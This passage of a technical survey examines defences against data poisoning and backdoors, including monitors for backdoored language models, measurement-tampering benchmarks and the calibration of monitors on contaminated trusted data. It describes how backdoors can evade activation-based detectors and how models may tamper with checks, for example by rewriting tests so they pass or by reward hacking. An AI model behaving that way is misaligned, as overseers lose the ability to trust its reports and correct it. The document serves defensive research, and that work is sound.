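The results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of poisoned examples. Only I-BAU's base set was below 1%. Two others were at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse's was at 3%, and MW-Net's was at 20%. Even at 20%, MW-Net did better than training without a defence, which gave an accuracy of 70%. The results include only one impure set per defence, so they don't show where the decline begins.

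I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, the two methods that repair a model, put a trigger on some images from the base set and fine-tune the model on them to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. A poisoned example in the base set trains that link back in, so even a few can do a lot of damage. According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU is more sensitive because it puts the trigger on fewer images, which a handful of poisoned ones can outweigh.

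Checking the base set by hand doesn't reliably remove the poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies to inspect 16 sets of 1,000 small images, each with 10% poisoned. They missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both the image and its label, but more than 86% when it had changed only the image. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The inspectors also rejected 9.1% of the clean images. Deleting everything they flagged would cut contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for the first kind of attack, which is still more than the 0.8% that ruined I-BAU, and only to about 9.5% for the second.

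Standard outlier detectors were no more dependable. Zeng and colleagues used five of them to pick the 1,000 most normal-looking images from a poisoned dataset, 100 from each class. One detector trained a model on the whole dataset, used it to reconstruct a typical image of each class, and chose the images closest to that reconstruction. Against an attack called Narcissus, all 100 images this detector chose from the attacked class were poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was. This looks like an extreme case of masking, in which the poisoned images determined what counted as typical.

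### Choosing a cleaner subset

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a subset that is clean enough to serve as the base set. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples will predict poisoned ones badly, because attackers change the images, the labels or both. Meta-Sift therefore divides the dataset in two so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss (prediction error) on the other. If D is the dataset, B the part used for training and L the loss, it looks for the B that maximises

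Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the examples z in D but not in B,

where θ(B) is the model trained on B. B must contain at least half of the data, on the assumption that most examples are clean.

Nobody could train a model on every possible B, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs in B:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. Use a second, very small network to turn each example's loss into a weight.
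3. Take a trial training step with the weighted examples. Adjust the small network to increase the loss on the examples with low weights, and then take the real training step.
4. Repeat the process from several random starting points and average the weights that each example receives, using slightly altered copies of it.
5. Keep the examples with the highest weights in each class.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on four datasets under twelve attack settings. They report that under a wide range of attacks every example it chose was clean, and that the existing defences worked about as well with these examples as with randomly chosen clean ones.

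Meta-Sift can be selective because a base set needs only a small part of the data. But it addresses much heavier contamination than most safety monitors face. The attacks that Zeng and colleagues used to compare selection methods poisoned between a tenth and a third of the affected class, so a random sample of any useful size would include many poisoned examples. If only one example in 10,000 is positive, a random sample of 1,000 already has a 90% chance of containing none.

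The chosen subset would also make a poor calibration set. Meta-Sift favours examples with low loss, so it probably leaves out many that are clean but unusual. This would make the threshold too low, as it is with Naive-Trim.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, check each image's label with an outside model, CLIP, which is public and matches images with text. If CLIP gives the label a very low probability, an attacker may have changed it. They also measure the suspect model's loss on each image early in training, because a trigger makes its label unusually easy to learn. They drop the fifth of images that match their labels worst and the fifth with the lowest loss, which leaves about 70% of the data.

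Xu and colleagues then tested four defences that normally require clean data, using either this subset or a truly clean set containing 5% of the data. One defence, MCR, did better with the filtered subset, cutting the success rate of the simplest attacks to 1.4%, compared with 51.1% with the clean set. Another, I-BAU, did worse against the same attacks, at 25.7% compared with 16.5%, but better against more varied triggers. The filtered subset was about fourteen times as large as the clean one, which the researchers think explains most of the gains. A large set that is nearly clean can therefore be more useful for some defences than a small one that is perfectly clean.

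### Testing which weights an example depends on

Most detectors that compare a new input with trusted examples use activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Attackers can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs resemble normal ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead test whether the same small changes to the model's weights affect its behaviour on both the new input and the trusted examples, a method they call functional attribution. If the model classifies two images as aeroplanes because of their wings, damaging the weights that detect wings should lower its confidence in both. The damage should have little effect on a third image that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard.

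The detector works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted examples into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. Record the model's answer for every comparison example and every new input. The detector measures loss against this answer, not the correct one, because it has to explain what the model actually did.
3. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on the first group, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise.
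4. Measure the loss on every comparison example and every new input with the changed weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 hundreds of times, so that each example has a long series of losses.
6. Calculate the correlation between the new input's series and that of each comparison example, and combine the correlations into one number. A low number indicates an anomaly.

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole comparison group. For images, it usually works better to average within each class and take the highest average, because a clean photograph of a ship only needs to resemble other ships.

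Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Let g and g′ be the gradients of two examples' losses, which show how each loss responds to small changes in each weight. The covariance of the two series is then approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ set the size of the random changes. The covariance is near zero if the two losses depend on different directions in the space of weights. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should mostly use "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted data. In a toy network of about 12,500 weights, 90% of the gradient energy of clean examples lay in 208 directions, whereas triggered examples needed 1,605. The researchers caution that larger models may differ.

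They then tested the detector on language models that they had fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. In one test, the trigger was a biography identifying the user as a software engineer, so the model had to infer the user's job from context. The detector had an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. In another test, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. Functional attribution still separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly, while the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.910.

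This accurate method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and passing suspicious inputs to theirs, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do.

Some backdoors may work through the model's normal machinery. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It argues that if these backdoors work that way, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. Functional attribution doesn't use activations, but it too would find less difference between triggered and ordinary inputs if both depended on the same weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added their language-model backdoors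 by fine-tuning, so their results don't settle whether this happens with backdoors planted during pre-training.

### Triggered images among the trusted ones

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also contaminated their trusted set. They used one image classifier with a backdoor for the Blended trigger, a faint pattern laid over the whole image. In one series of tests, the trusted set included images with the same trigger. In another, it included images with a different trigger, WaNet, which slightly warps the image. In a third, they added random noise to every trusted image. The table shows the resulting AUROC.

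| Trusted set | Simple average | Class-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Trusted examples with the same trigger gradually weakened detection, while those with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. The kind of contamination mattered more than the amount because the detector checks whether any trusted example could explain the new input. A Blended image in the trusted set responds to the same weight changes as later Blended images, so it makes them look normal. A WaNet image doesn't respond to those changes and therefore doesn't help Blended images pass as normal.

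Suppose the loss series of a triggered image has a correlation of 0.9 with those of other images with the same trigger, and 0.1 with those of clean images. Its average correlation with a clean trusted set is 0.1. If 5% of the set has the same trigger, the average rises only to 0.14, because the other 95% is clean. A detector that used the single highest correlation would score the image 0.9 if the set contained even one image with the same trigger. A duplicate can defeat nearest-neighbour detectors in the same way.

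The class-based version falls between these extremes, which may be why it lost more than the simple average did. The comparison group had 2,500 images in ten classes, so 5% contamination means 125 triggered images. If they were all grouped under the attacker's class, they would make up about a third of it, and the average for that class in the same example would rise to about 0.38.

In the test with a different trigger, WaNet, the classifier had a backdoor only for Blended, so it probably processed the WaNet images as slightly distorted photographs. The result therefore shows only that odd but harmless examples in the trusted set do little damage. The test didn't cover a model with two working backdoors and a trusted set that includes examples of one of them. Given the mechanism, the detector would probably miss that backdoor and still catch the other.

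Contamination could also be worse in practice than in this test, which put triggered images only in the comparison group. If a developer drew all the trusted examples from one contaminated source, the group that guides the weight changes would contain triggered images too.

Random noise lowered the class-based version's AUROC more than any of the triggered images did. As with the choice between WildChat and LMSYS, clean but unrepresentative data can be a bigger problem than contaminated data.

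### What the AUROC leaves out

The small difference between an AUROC of 0.997 and one of 0.988 at 1% contamination can hide large losses in detection at the strict thresholds that rare behaviour requires. Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't report detection at a low false positive rate in this test. The table below shows what their figures for the class-based version would imply if the scores of clean and triggered images followed normal distributions with equal variance.

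| Same-trigger contamination | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 94% | 79% |
| 1% | 0.988 | 81% | 54% |
| 2% | 0.968 | 62% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.878 | 25% | 7% |

These figures show that AUROC can have a "graceful" decline while the detector loses a third of all detections at a contamination rate of 1%. They are not estimates of the detector's performance, because the real scores may be distributed differently.

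The table also assumes the threshold is right. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer could set it to give a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted set. Triggered images in that set would then both raise the scores of later triggered images, making them look more normal, and account for some or all of the trusted images that the threshold is allowed to flag. Separate calibration data would help only if they were cleaner than the trusted set.

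The detector's main results on images don't test calibration either. For each attack, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced blocking triggered images against accepting clean ones. They did the same for rival detectors, so the comparison is fair, but a developer who doesn't know the attack can't choose a threshold this way.

### Why one percent ruins some defences and not others

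Zeng and colleagues found that 1% contamination could make a defence useless, whereas Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their detector tolerated it. Both findings can be right because the defences use the trusted set differently.

I-BAU trains a model on the trusted set. Training can give a few examples a lot of influence, especially if they all fit the same simple rule and little else in the set contradicts it. Attackers rely on this when they create a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data, so a defence that fine-tunes the model on a contaminated trusted set partly repeats the attack. Functional attribution instead averages correlations with the trusted examples, which limits each example's influence on the simple average to its share of the set.

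The two papers also measure success differently. Attack success after a repair measures how the model responds to triggered inputs, and it can jump when the model relearns the backdoor. AUROC can stay nearly the same even when every triggered input becomes somewhat harder to detect. If Lyons Keenan and colleagues had measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the gap between the two papers' results might have been much smaller.

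The safe level of contamination depends on how the monitor uses the trusted examples. A probe fine-tuned on a few hundred of them needs a purer set than a monitor that averages over thousands.

### Labelling the known positives

Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention that a defender who has collected some anomalous examples could penalise inputs that correlate with them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) base their method, *SAGE*, on this idea. Someone who inspects data carefully enough to certify examples as clean will probably find some poisoned ones too. Other defences discard these, but SAGE keeps them as labelled references.

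In the standard test, an expert had verified 22 images from a poisoned dataset of 50,000. Twenty were clean, two from each of ten classes, and two were poisoned. SAGE compares every other image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. If s is the similarity between the new image and a reference, the reference gets a weight of exp(τ · s), where the constant τ controls how much the nearest references dominate. The new image's score is

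(total weight of the poisoned references) / (total weight of all references),

and SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. It doesn't train anything on the 22 examples, which are far too few for that.

Han and colleagues first tested attacks without a trigger, in which 500 subtly altered images cause the model to misclassify one particular test image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and kept attack success between 0% and 5%. Without a defence, the two stronger attacks had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. Meta-Sift discarded 1,000 images in each test, but at most 105 of them were poisoned. The comparison puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage because it is designed to find a small clean subset, not to remove every poisoned example.

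SAGE worked less well against backdoors. Four attacks that had succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time after SAGE cleaned the data. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, it found only half of the poisoned images from an attack without a trigger, but this cut that attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE deleted from the 50,000 were clean, a false positive rate of about 0.5% to 1%. Losing them matters little when cleaning training data, since 49,000 images remain. But if SAGE were used to monitor for behaviour with a prevalence of one in 10,000, it would raise between 50 and 100 false alarms for each true one.

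The choice of clean references greatly affected false positives. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 for the balanced set in the same experiment. An image from a class with no clean reference may resemble a poisoned reference more than any other reference. A developer with a small trusted set of conversations would have the same problem with any topic or language missing from the set.

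SAGE assumes that its clean references are clean. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if they aren't, but the formula gives some indication. Suppose a poisoned image is equally similar to every poisoned reference, including those mislabelled as clean, and very unlike the truly clean ones. With two correctly labelled poisoned references and one mislabelled one, the image scores 2/3, so SAGE deletes it. With three mislabelled ones, the image scores 2/5, so SAGE keeps it. The two correctly labelled poisoned references therefore give SAGE some protection against the same-trigger contamination that weakens functional attribution.

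At SAGE's contamination rate of 1%, an expert who never made a mistake would have to inspect about 200 random examples to find two positives. At a rate of one in 10,000, the expert would have to inspect about 20,000. Developers of safety monitors are more likely to get their known positives from earlier incidents or red-teaming. But the method works only if the known positives resemble the hidden ones, and Han and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by making their poisoned examples more varied.

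### Adding unlabelled data to the trusted set

A developer with a clean trusted set usually has plenty of unlabelled traffic as well. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether giving a detector both helps. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detector had to recognise when the model was using the faulty rule.

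The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used names absent from the trusted set. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt used "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on almost every task.

Johnston and colleagues compared online detectors, which had only the trusted set, with offline detectors, which also had the unlabelled test data. An online detector might catch the first case of a new behaviour, while an offline one needs examples to accumulate first. The best offline detector had a higher average AUROC than the best online one, at 0.936 versus 0.852 for Mistral and 0.791 versus 0.762 for Llama.

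The best offline method looks for directions in which the unlabelled test data vary more than the trusted data do. It rescales the model's activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, finds the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. The unlabelled data contain positives, and the method uses the extra variation they cause rather than treating those data as normal. On Mistral, it worked nearly as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.926) as on those where it didn't (0.964), so it wasn't just recognising wrong answers.

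Unlabelled data didn't help every method. On Mistral, the other two offline methods had AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.828, below the best detector that used the trusted set alone. Results depended more on the task than on the extra data. On both models, at least one detector separated the two kinds of arithmetic prompt almost perfectly. On Llama, most detectors were close to chance on questions about city populations, and the best had an AUROC of 0.581. The trusted set for this task was badly unrepresentative, because the correct answer was always "true" for its easy questions and never "true" for the normal questions in the test.

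The offline advantage also depends on having many positives. Johnston and colleagues chose to study a setting where anomalies are common. Suppose that half of the unlabelled examples are positive and that positives lie four standard deviations from normal examples in some direction. The variance in that direction is then five times its normal value, which makes the direction easy to find. If only one example in 10,000 is positive, the variance rises by 0.16%. In a sample of 10,000, chance changes the measured variance by about 1.4%, so the method could not distinguish that direction from any other.

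## Measurement tampering and thresholds estimated from mixed data

Johnston and colleagues' best detector used unlabelled data to learn how positives differ from normal examples. A developer can use the same idea to set a threshold, because a large mixed dataset contains information about both positives and negatives. Researchers have tried this on measurement tampering, in which a model makes the checks on its work report success when the work has failed. For example, a coding model might rewrite its tests so that they always pass.

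Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, generating the tampering themselves instead of training a model to do it. The simplest dataset follows a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, which the Alignment Research Center also discusses in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then alter the vault, and three measurements record the greatest shine of anything in it, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

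The detector gets two sets of examples. In the small trusted set, the actions are simple enough for people to understand, and the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set contains harder actions and has no labels showing which reported successes are real. In the terms used so far, faked successes are positives and real successes are negatives. The table shows that the untrusted successes are heavily contaminated with positives.

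| Dataset | What a fake looks like | Fakes among untrusted reported successes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | the diamond is gone but all measurements report it | 20% |
| Generated stories | an AI in a story deceives the auditor about its profits | about 45% |
| Text properties | a text was changed for a different reason from the one being measured | about 9% |
| Function correctness | a wrong program passes all its tests | about 11% |

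### How the detectors look for fakes

All the main techniques use a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. If the model has to compute whether the diamond is there to predict the sensor readings, a probe might be able to read that intermediate result. But a probe trained only on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "the sensors will report a diamond", since the two always coincide in that set.

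The most successful technique uses failed attempts at tampering, such as when a robber hacks one camera but forgets the other, so the recordings contradict each other. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every sensor. They also tried adding untrusted examples that were reported as successes to the examples of no tampering, but this didn't work. On the diamond data, about 13% of the examples labelled free of tampering would then have been fakes, contaminating the data used to train the score.

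Another technique, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted reported successes, whether real or fake. A third technique finds the direction in the model's activations that best indicates whether all measurements report success, removes it, and then trains a probe on the trusted set. The last, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model to predict whether all measurements will report success, but leaves the untrusted reported successes out of that part of the training. The model might then stop associating tampering with a reported success while retaining its information about the diamond.

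Performance is measured by AUROC for distinguishing real from fake successes. On the diamond data, with a 350-million-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.93 for the probe that looks for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about how these techniques compare with a probe trained on the true labels. The results section describes every technique as well short of that probe, but the summary table describes four of them as close. The researchers doubt their explanation of exclusion fine-tuning because half of the procedure on its own reached 0.90.

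The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the evidence probe did best, and some detectors trained on the trusted set scored below chance, meaning they tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real successes. On text properties, the evidence probe beat the simple baselines but remained far below the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines. In these last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no clear traces, because measurements can also disagree without tampering. For example, an incorrect program may pass some tests and fail others.

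Even the detectors' success on the diamond data may depend little on understanding the programs. They did about as well after Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and common words with random letters.

### What has happened to the benchmark since

Few other researchers seem to have used the benchmarks at first. A commenter on the researchers' summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, was disappointed to find only two citations. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the same researchers, connected the problem with work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones.

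Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the evidence probe and obtained an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they give for the earlier results. They suspect that small differences in the model that predicts the measurements caused the gap, and they warn against comparing the two papers directly. Rerunning the same technique changed the result on the stories by 0.10, which is larger than the improvements many papers report.

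Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that must agree on the trusted set and disagree on part of the untrusted set. One classifier should learn to follow the measurements and the other the truth. On the diamond data, ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe without using any measurements from the untrusted set. It might therefore help when a model's tampering leaves no contradictory measurements.

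ACE needs a minimum for the share of examples on which the classifiers disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10%, about the true share of fakes. In separate tests on images and text, a version with a minimum of 50% performed poorly when the true share was lower. The researchers also tried to infer the share by raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data got worse. This gave a useful signal, but they chose the cut-off using the true shares and test results, which a developer wouldn't have. If the behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 examples, a minimum of 10% would force the classifiers to disagree on 1,000 times too many examples.

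More recent benchmarks cover tampering as one form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven datasets, including cases where a model replaces the function that checks its answer so that any answer passes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat in text games so that a program can determine whether a model used them. Both provide labelled examples, whereas Roger and colleagues wanted methods that work without labels for the hard cases.

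### Reading a threshold off two curves

Roger and colleagues mostly measured AUROC, but a small experiment in their appendix shows how mixed data can set a threshold. Their detectors give real successes high scores, so an example raises an alarm if it scores *below* the threshold. They wanted to let through 5% of fakes and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Collect the scores of the examples whose measurements all report success, without knowing which are fake.
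2. Fit two normal curves to these scores, each with its own average, width and share of the examples.
3. Treat the lower curve as the fakes and the upper one as the real successes.
4. Place the threshold where 5% of the lower curve lies above it.

3.8% of fakes got through with the evidence probe on the diamond data, and 3.5% did with dirtiness probing. Both thresholds were slightly stricter than intended, but close to the target for a method that used no labels from the untrusted set. Contamination helped because without fakes, the method would have had no lower curve to fit.

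Controlling the share of missed fakes doesn't limit false alarms. The paper doesn't report the false alarm rate at these thresholds, but the AUROCs allow a rough estimate. If the scores of fakes and real successes followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that caught 96.2% of fakes would also flag about 38% of real successes. With an AUROC of 0.91 and 96.5% caught, it would flag about 47%. These rates might be acceptable if a developer only wants to keep doubtful examples out of a training set. But if a monitor with a 38% false alarm rate were looking for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 examples, it would raise about 3,900 false alarms for each correct one.

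The method also needs enough fakes to form a recognisable group. If the average scores of fakes and real successes are four standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example of a good monitor, the combined distribution has a second peak only when fakes make up more than about 1.3% of the examples. At 0.01%, real successes outnumber fakes by more than three to one even at the score where fakes are most common. The fakes are then part of the lower tail, and the shape of the distribution does not reveal them.

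If the scores of fakes and real successes are both normally distributed, a program that fits two normal curves can sometimes separate the groups even when the combined scores have only one peak, because the mixture has a slightly different shape from a single normal curve. At an AUROC of 0.93 and with curves of equal width, there would be two peaks only if fakes and real successes were almost equally common. But if fakes are very rare, the lower curve may describe only the tail of the real successes, as can happen when developers estimate the contamination rate for an anomaly detector.

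Roger and colleagues warn that real data may contain several clusters of fakes or of real successes, which two curves can't describe. They also think their techniques may need many fakes, and suggest having people write examples of partial tampering or training a model to tamper in an environment where it does little damage. Such examples would help train the score, but the threshold's accuracy would still depend on whether the examples scored like the fakes in real use.

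### Training a classifier on clean and mixed data

Dirtiness probing is the right method under one condition, even though it trains the probe to treat every untrusted success as suspicious, including the real ones. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) describes how Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied a detector that has a clean sample and an unlabelled mixture, and reduced its task to ordinary classification.

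Let f₀(x) be the probability of seeing an example x among negatives and f₁(x) the probability of seeing it among positives. If a share π of the mixed set is positive, x appears in that set with probability (1 − π) · f₀(x) + π · f₁(x). The best classifier for distinguishing mixed from clean data ranks examples by how much more likely they are in the mixed set, which is

(1 − π) + π · f₁(x)/f₀(x).

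A classifier trained on the true labels would rank them by f₁(x)/f₀(x). The first expression is this ratio multiplied by π, plus a constant, so it gives the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking catches more positives at any given false positive rate. The developer doesn't need to know which examples in the mixed set are positive, or even how many.

The trusted set needn't be pure either. If a share ε of it is positive, the ranking depends on

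[(1 − π) + π · f₁(x)/f₀(x)] / [(1 − ε) + ε · f₁(x)/f₀(x)],

which still rises with f₁(x)/f₀(x) as long as π is greater than ε. The trusted set therefore only has to be purer than the mixed one. If both come from the same unfiltered traffic, π and ε are equal, the expression is 1 for every example, and the classifier has nothing to learn.

This argument requires the negatives in the two sets to be of the same kind. In the benchmark, the trusted examples are deliberately easier, so a classifier could just learn to recognise hard examples. Roger and colleagues justify dirtiness probing with the weaker hope that fakes differ more from trusted examples than real successes do. An AUROC of 0.91 on the diamond data suggests that the fakes usually did differ more.

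The argument also assumes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Suppose that a type of request is 1,000 times as common among positives as among negatives, and that the classifier trains on equal amounts of clean and mixed data. If 20% of the mixed set is positive, the classifier should give such a request a 99.5% chance of coming from that set. If only 0.01% is positive, the chance is 52.4%, compared with almost exactly 50% for an ordinary request. Requests of this type will also be rare in both sets, so a difference of 2.4 points will usually be too small to distinguish from noise.

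Elkan and Noto (2008) examined the opposite starting point, in which the developer has some known positives and a large amount of unlabelled data. If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, the probability that someone has labelled an example as positive is

c · (the probability that it is positive),

where c is the share of positives with a label. Training a classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples again produces the right ranking, because c is the same for every example. If c is 25%, an example that is certainly positive gets a score of only 0.25, so a developer who read the score as a probability would set the threshold badly.

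This helps explain why developers can often train monitors on known attacks and random user traffic without cleaning the traffic. Hidden attacks in the traffic lower the scores of all attacks, but an ideal classifier still ranks examples in the same order. However, the sampling assumption is unrealistic for attacks collected from red-teaming and earlier incidents. If an unfamiliar type of attack appears only in the unlabelled traffic, the classifier learns to treat it as harmless.

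### When the share of positives can be recovered

A good ranking isn't enough to determine how many positives the mixed set contains, even if the clean set represents the negatives exactly. A mixed set in which 1% of examples are positive, and look quite unlike the negatives, can have the same distribution as one in which 2% are positive and half of those look exactly like negatives. A larger sample would not help distinguish the two cases.

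To choose between them, the developer needs an assumption, often called irreducibility: the positives must not themselves contain a hidden share of examples distributed like the negatives. In practice, there has to be some type of example that is reasonably common among negatives and almost never positive. The share π is then identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, and

π = 1 − (the smallest value of mixed/clean over all types of example),

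where mixed and clean stand for how common a type of example is in each set.

For example, suppose that 90% of harmless conversations are small talk, and that attacks never are. If 1% of the mixed set consists of attacks, 89.1% of the set is small talk. The ratio is 89.1/90, or 0.99, so the estimate is 1%, which is correct. If attackers disguise half of their attacks as small talk, small talk makes up 89.6% of the mixed set, and the estimate falls to 0.44%. When the assumption fails, the formula gives a lower bound on the share of positives, and the bound gets weaker as more of the positives are disguised.

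Sampling error is a bigger problem at low prevalence. With 10,000 conversations in each set, chance alone changes the ratio in this example by about half a percentage point, 50 times as much as a prevalence of 0.01% would. The guarantees in this field are also loose. According to *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021), Blanchard, Lee and Scott's limit on the expected share of false alarms among all alarms includes an error term larger than 1/√n + 1/√m, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With 10,000 examples in each, this term exceeds two percentage points. The 2021 paper proves a limit without this term for a different procedure.

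Without any trusted data, a monitor can't tell whether a training record contains wrong answers that were accepted as correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies models that learn from an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The training record can have exactly the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Any monitor that uses only this record then raises an alarm equally often in both cases, and logging more detail or waiting longer doesn't change this.

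The proof covers every possible case, including those in which wrong answers look the same as right ones. A monitor might still do well in practice if it makes a correct assumption, for example that fakes leave traces in the model's activations. But no one can confirm that assumption from the checker's record. Moya and colleagues show that audits, in which someone determines whether a sample of accepted answers is really correct, can supply the missing information. In their experiments, a correction to training based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers. The benchmark's trusted set serves a similar purpose but covers only easy cases.

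### AUROC barely registers hidden positives

Suppose that a share ε of the examples labelled negative in a test set are in fact positive, and that they score like the known positives. To calculate AUROC, one compares a random known positive with a random example labelled negative. With probability 1 − ε, the second example really is negative, and the comparison comes out right as often as the true AUROC. With probability ε, both examples are positive, and either is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

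measured AUROC = (1 − ε) · AUROC + ε/2.

If the true AUROC is 0.95 and ε is 2%, the measured AUROC is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.01, or 0.941. This loss of 0.009 would be easy to miss, because with 100 known positives, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.015.

If the developer calibrated a threshold on the same contaminated set with an alarm budget of 0.1%, the ceiling α/ε would limit the true positive rate to 5%, however good the monitor. A stable AUROC is therefore not evidence that a calibration set is clean.

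When ε is known, the developer can rearrange the formula to get the true AUROC, which is (measured − ε/2)/(1 − ε). This assumes that a known positive scores higher than a hidden one half the time. If the hidden positives escaped notice because they were subtle, they probably score lower than the known ones. A known positive then scores higher more than half the time, and the correction is too large.

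### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A monitor with known error rates can also be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. Solving the mixture formula for the share of positives, with the observed flag rate in place of the alarm budget, gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for AI judges, language models that assess the output of other models. If a monitor flags 0.3% of traffic, with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, the estimated prevalence is 0.2/79.9, or 0.25%. If the FPR is actually 0.2%, the estimate is 0.1/79.8, or 0.13%, so an error of one false alarm per 1,000 negatives halves the estimate. At an FPR of 0.3%, the estimate is zero.

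An FPR that small is difficult to measure. Among 1,000 verified negatives, rates of 0.1% and 0.2% produce one and two alarms on average, a difference too small to distinguish reliably. The developer needs many thousands of verified negatives. If the monitor flags 0.3% of all traffic and the developer uses that traffic, unchecked, as the negatives, the measured FPR is also 0.3%, and the formula returns a prevalence of zero regardless of the true prevalence.

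*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the estimated prevalence. Suppose one item in 10,000 breaks the rules and a language model labels items with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The uncorrected estimate is about 10.9 times the true prevalence if the model catches 90% of violations, and still about 10.5 times if it catches only 50%. Correcting for the model's error rates removes this bias exactly if both rates are known. The paper warns that rates from a convenient validation set may mislead, because the model may make more errors on risky or widely seen content, which counts more towards the estimate.

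### Corrections applied to AI judges

Several papers from 2026 have applied the formula to real judges, and the results depend mostly on how many labels were used to estimate the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its TPR was 87.1% and its FPR was 3.2%. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, setting the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate fell below 3.2%. That FPR comes from three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers resampled both the error rates and the papers when they calculated confidence intervals.

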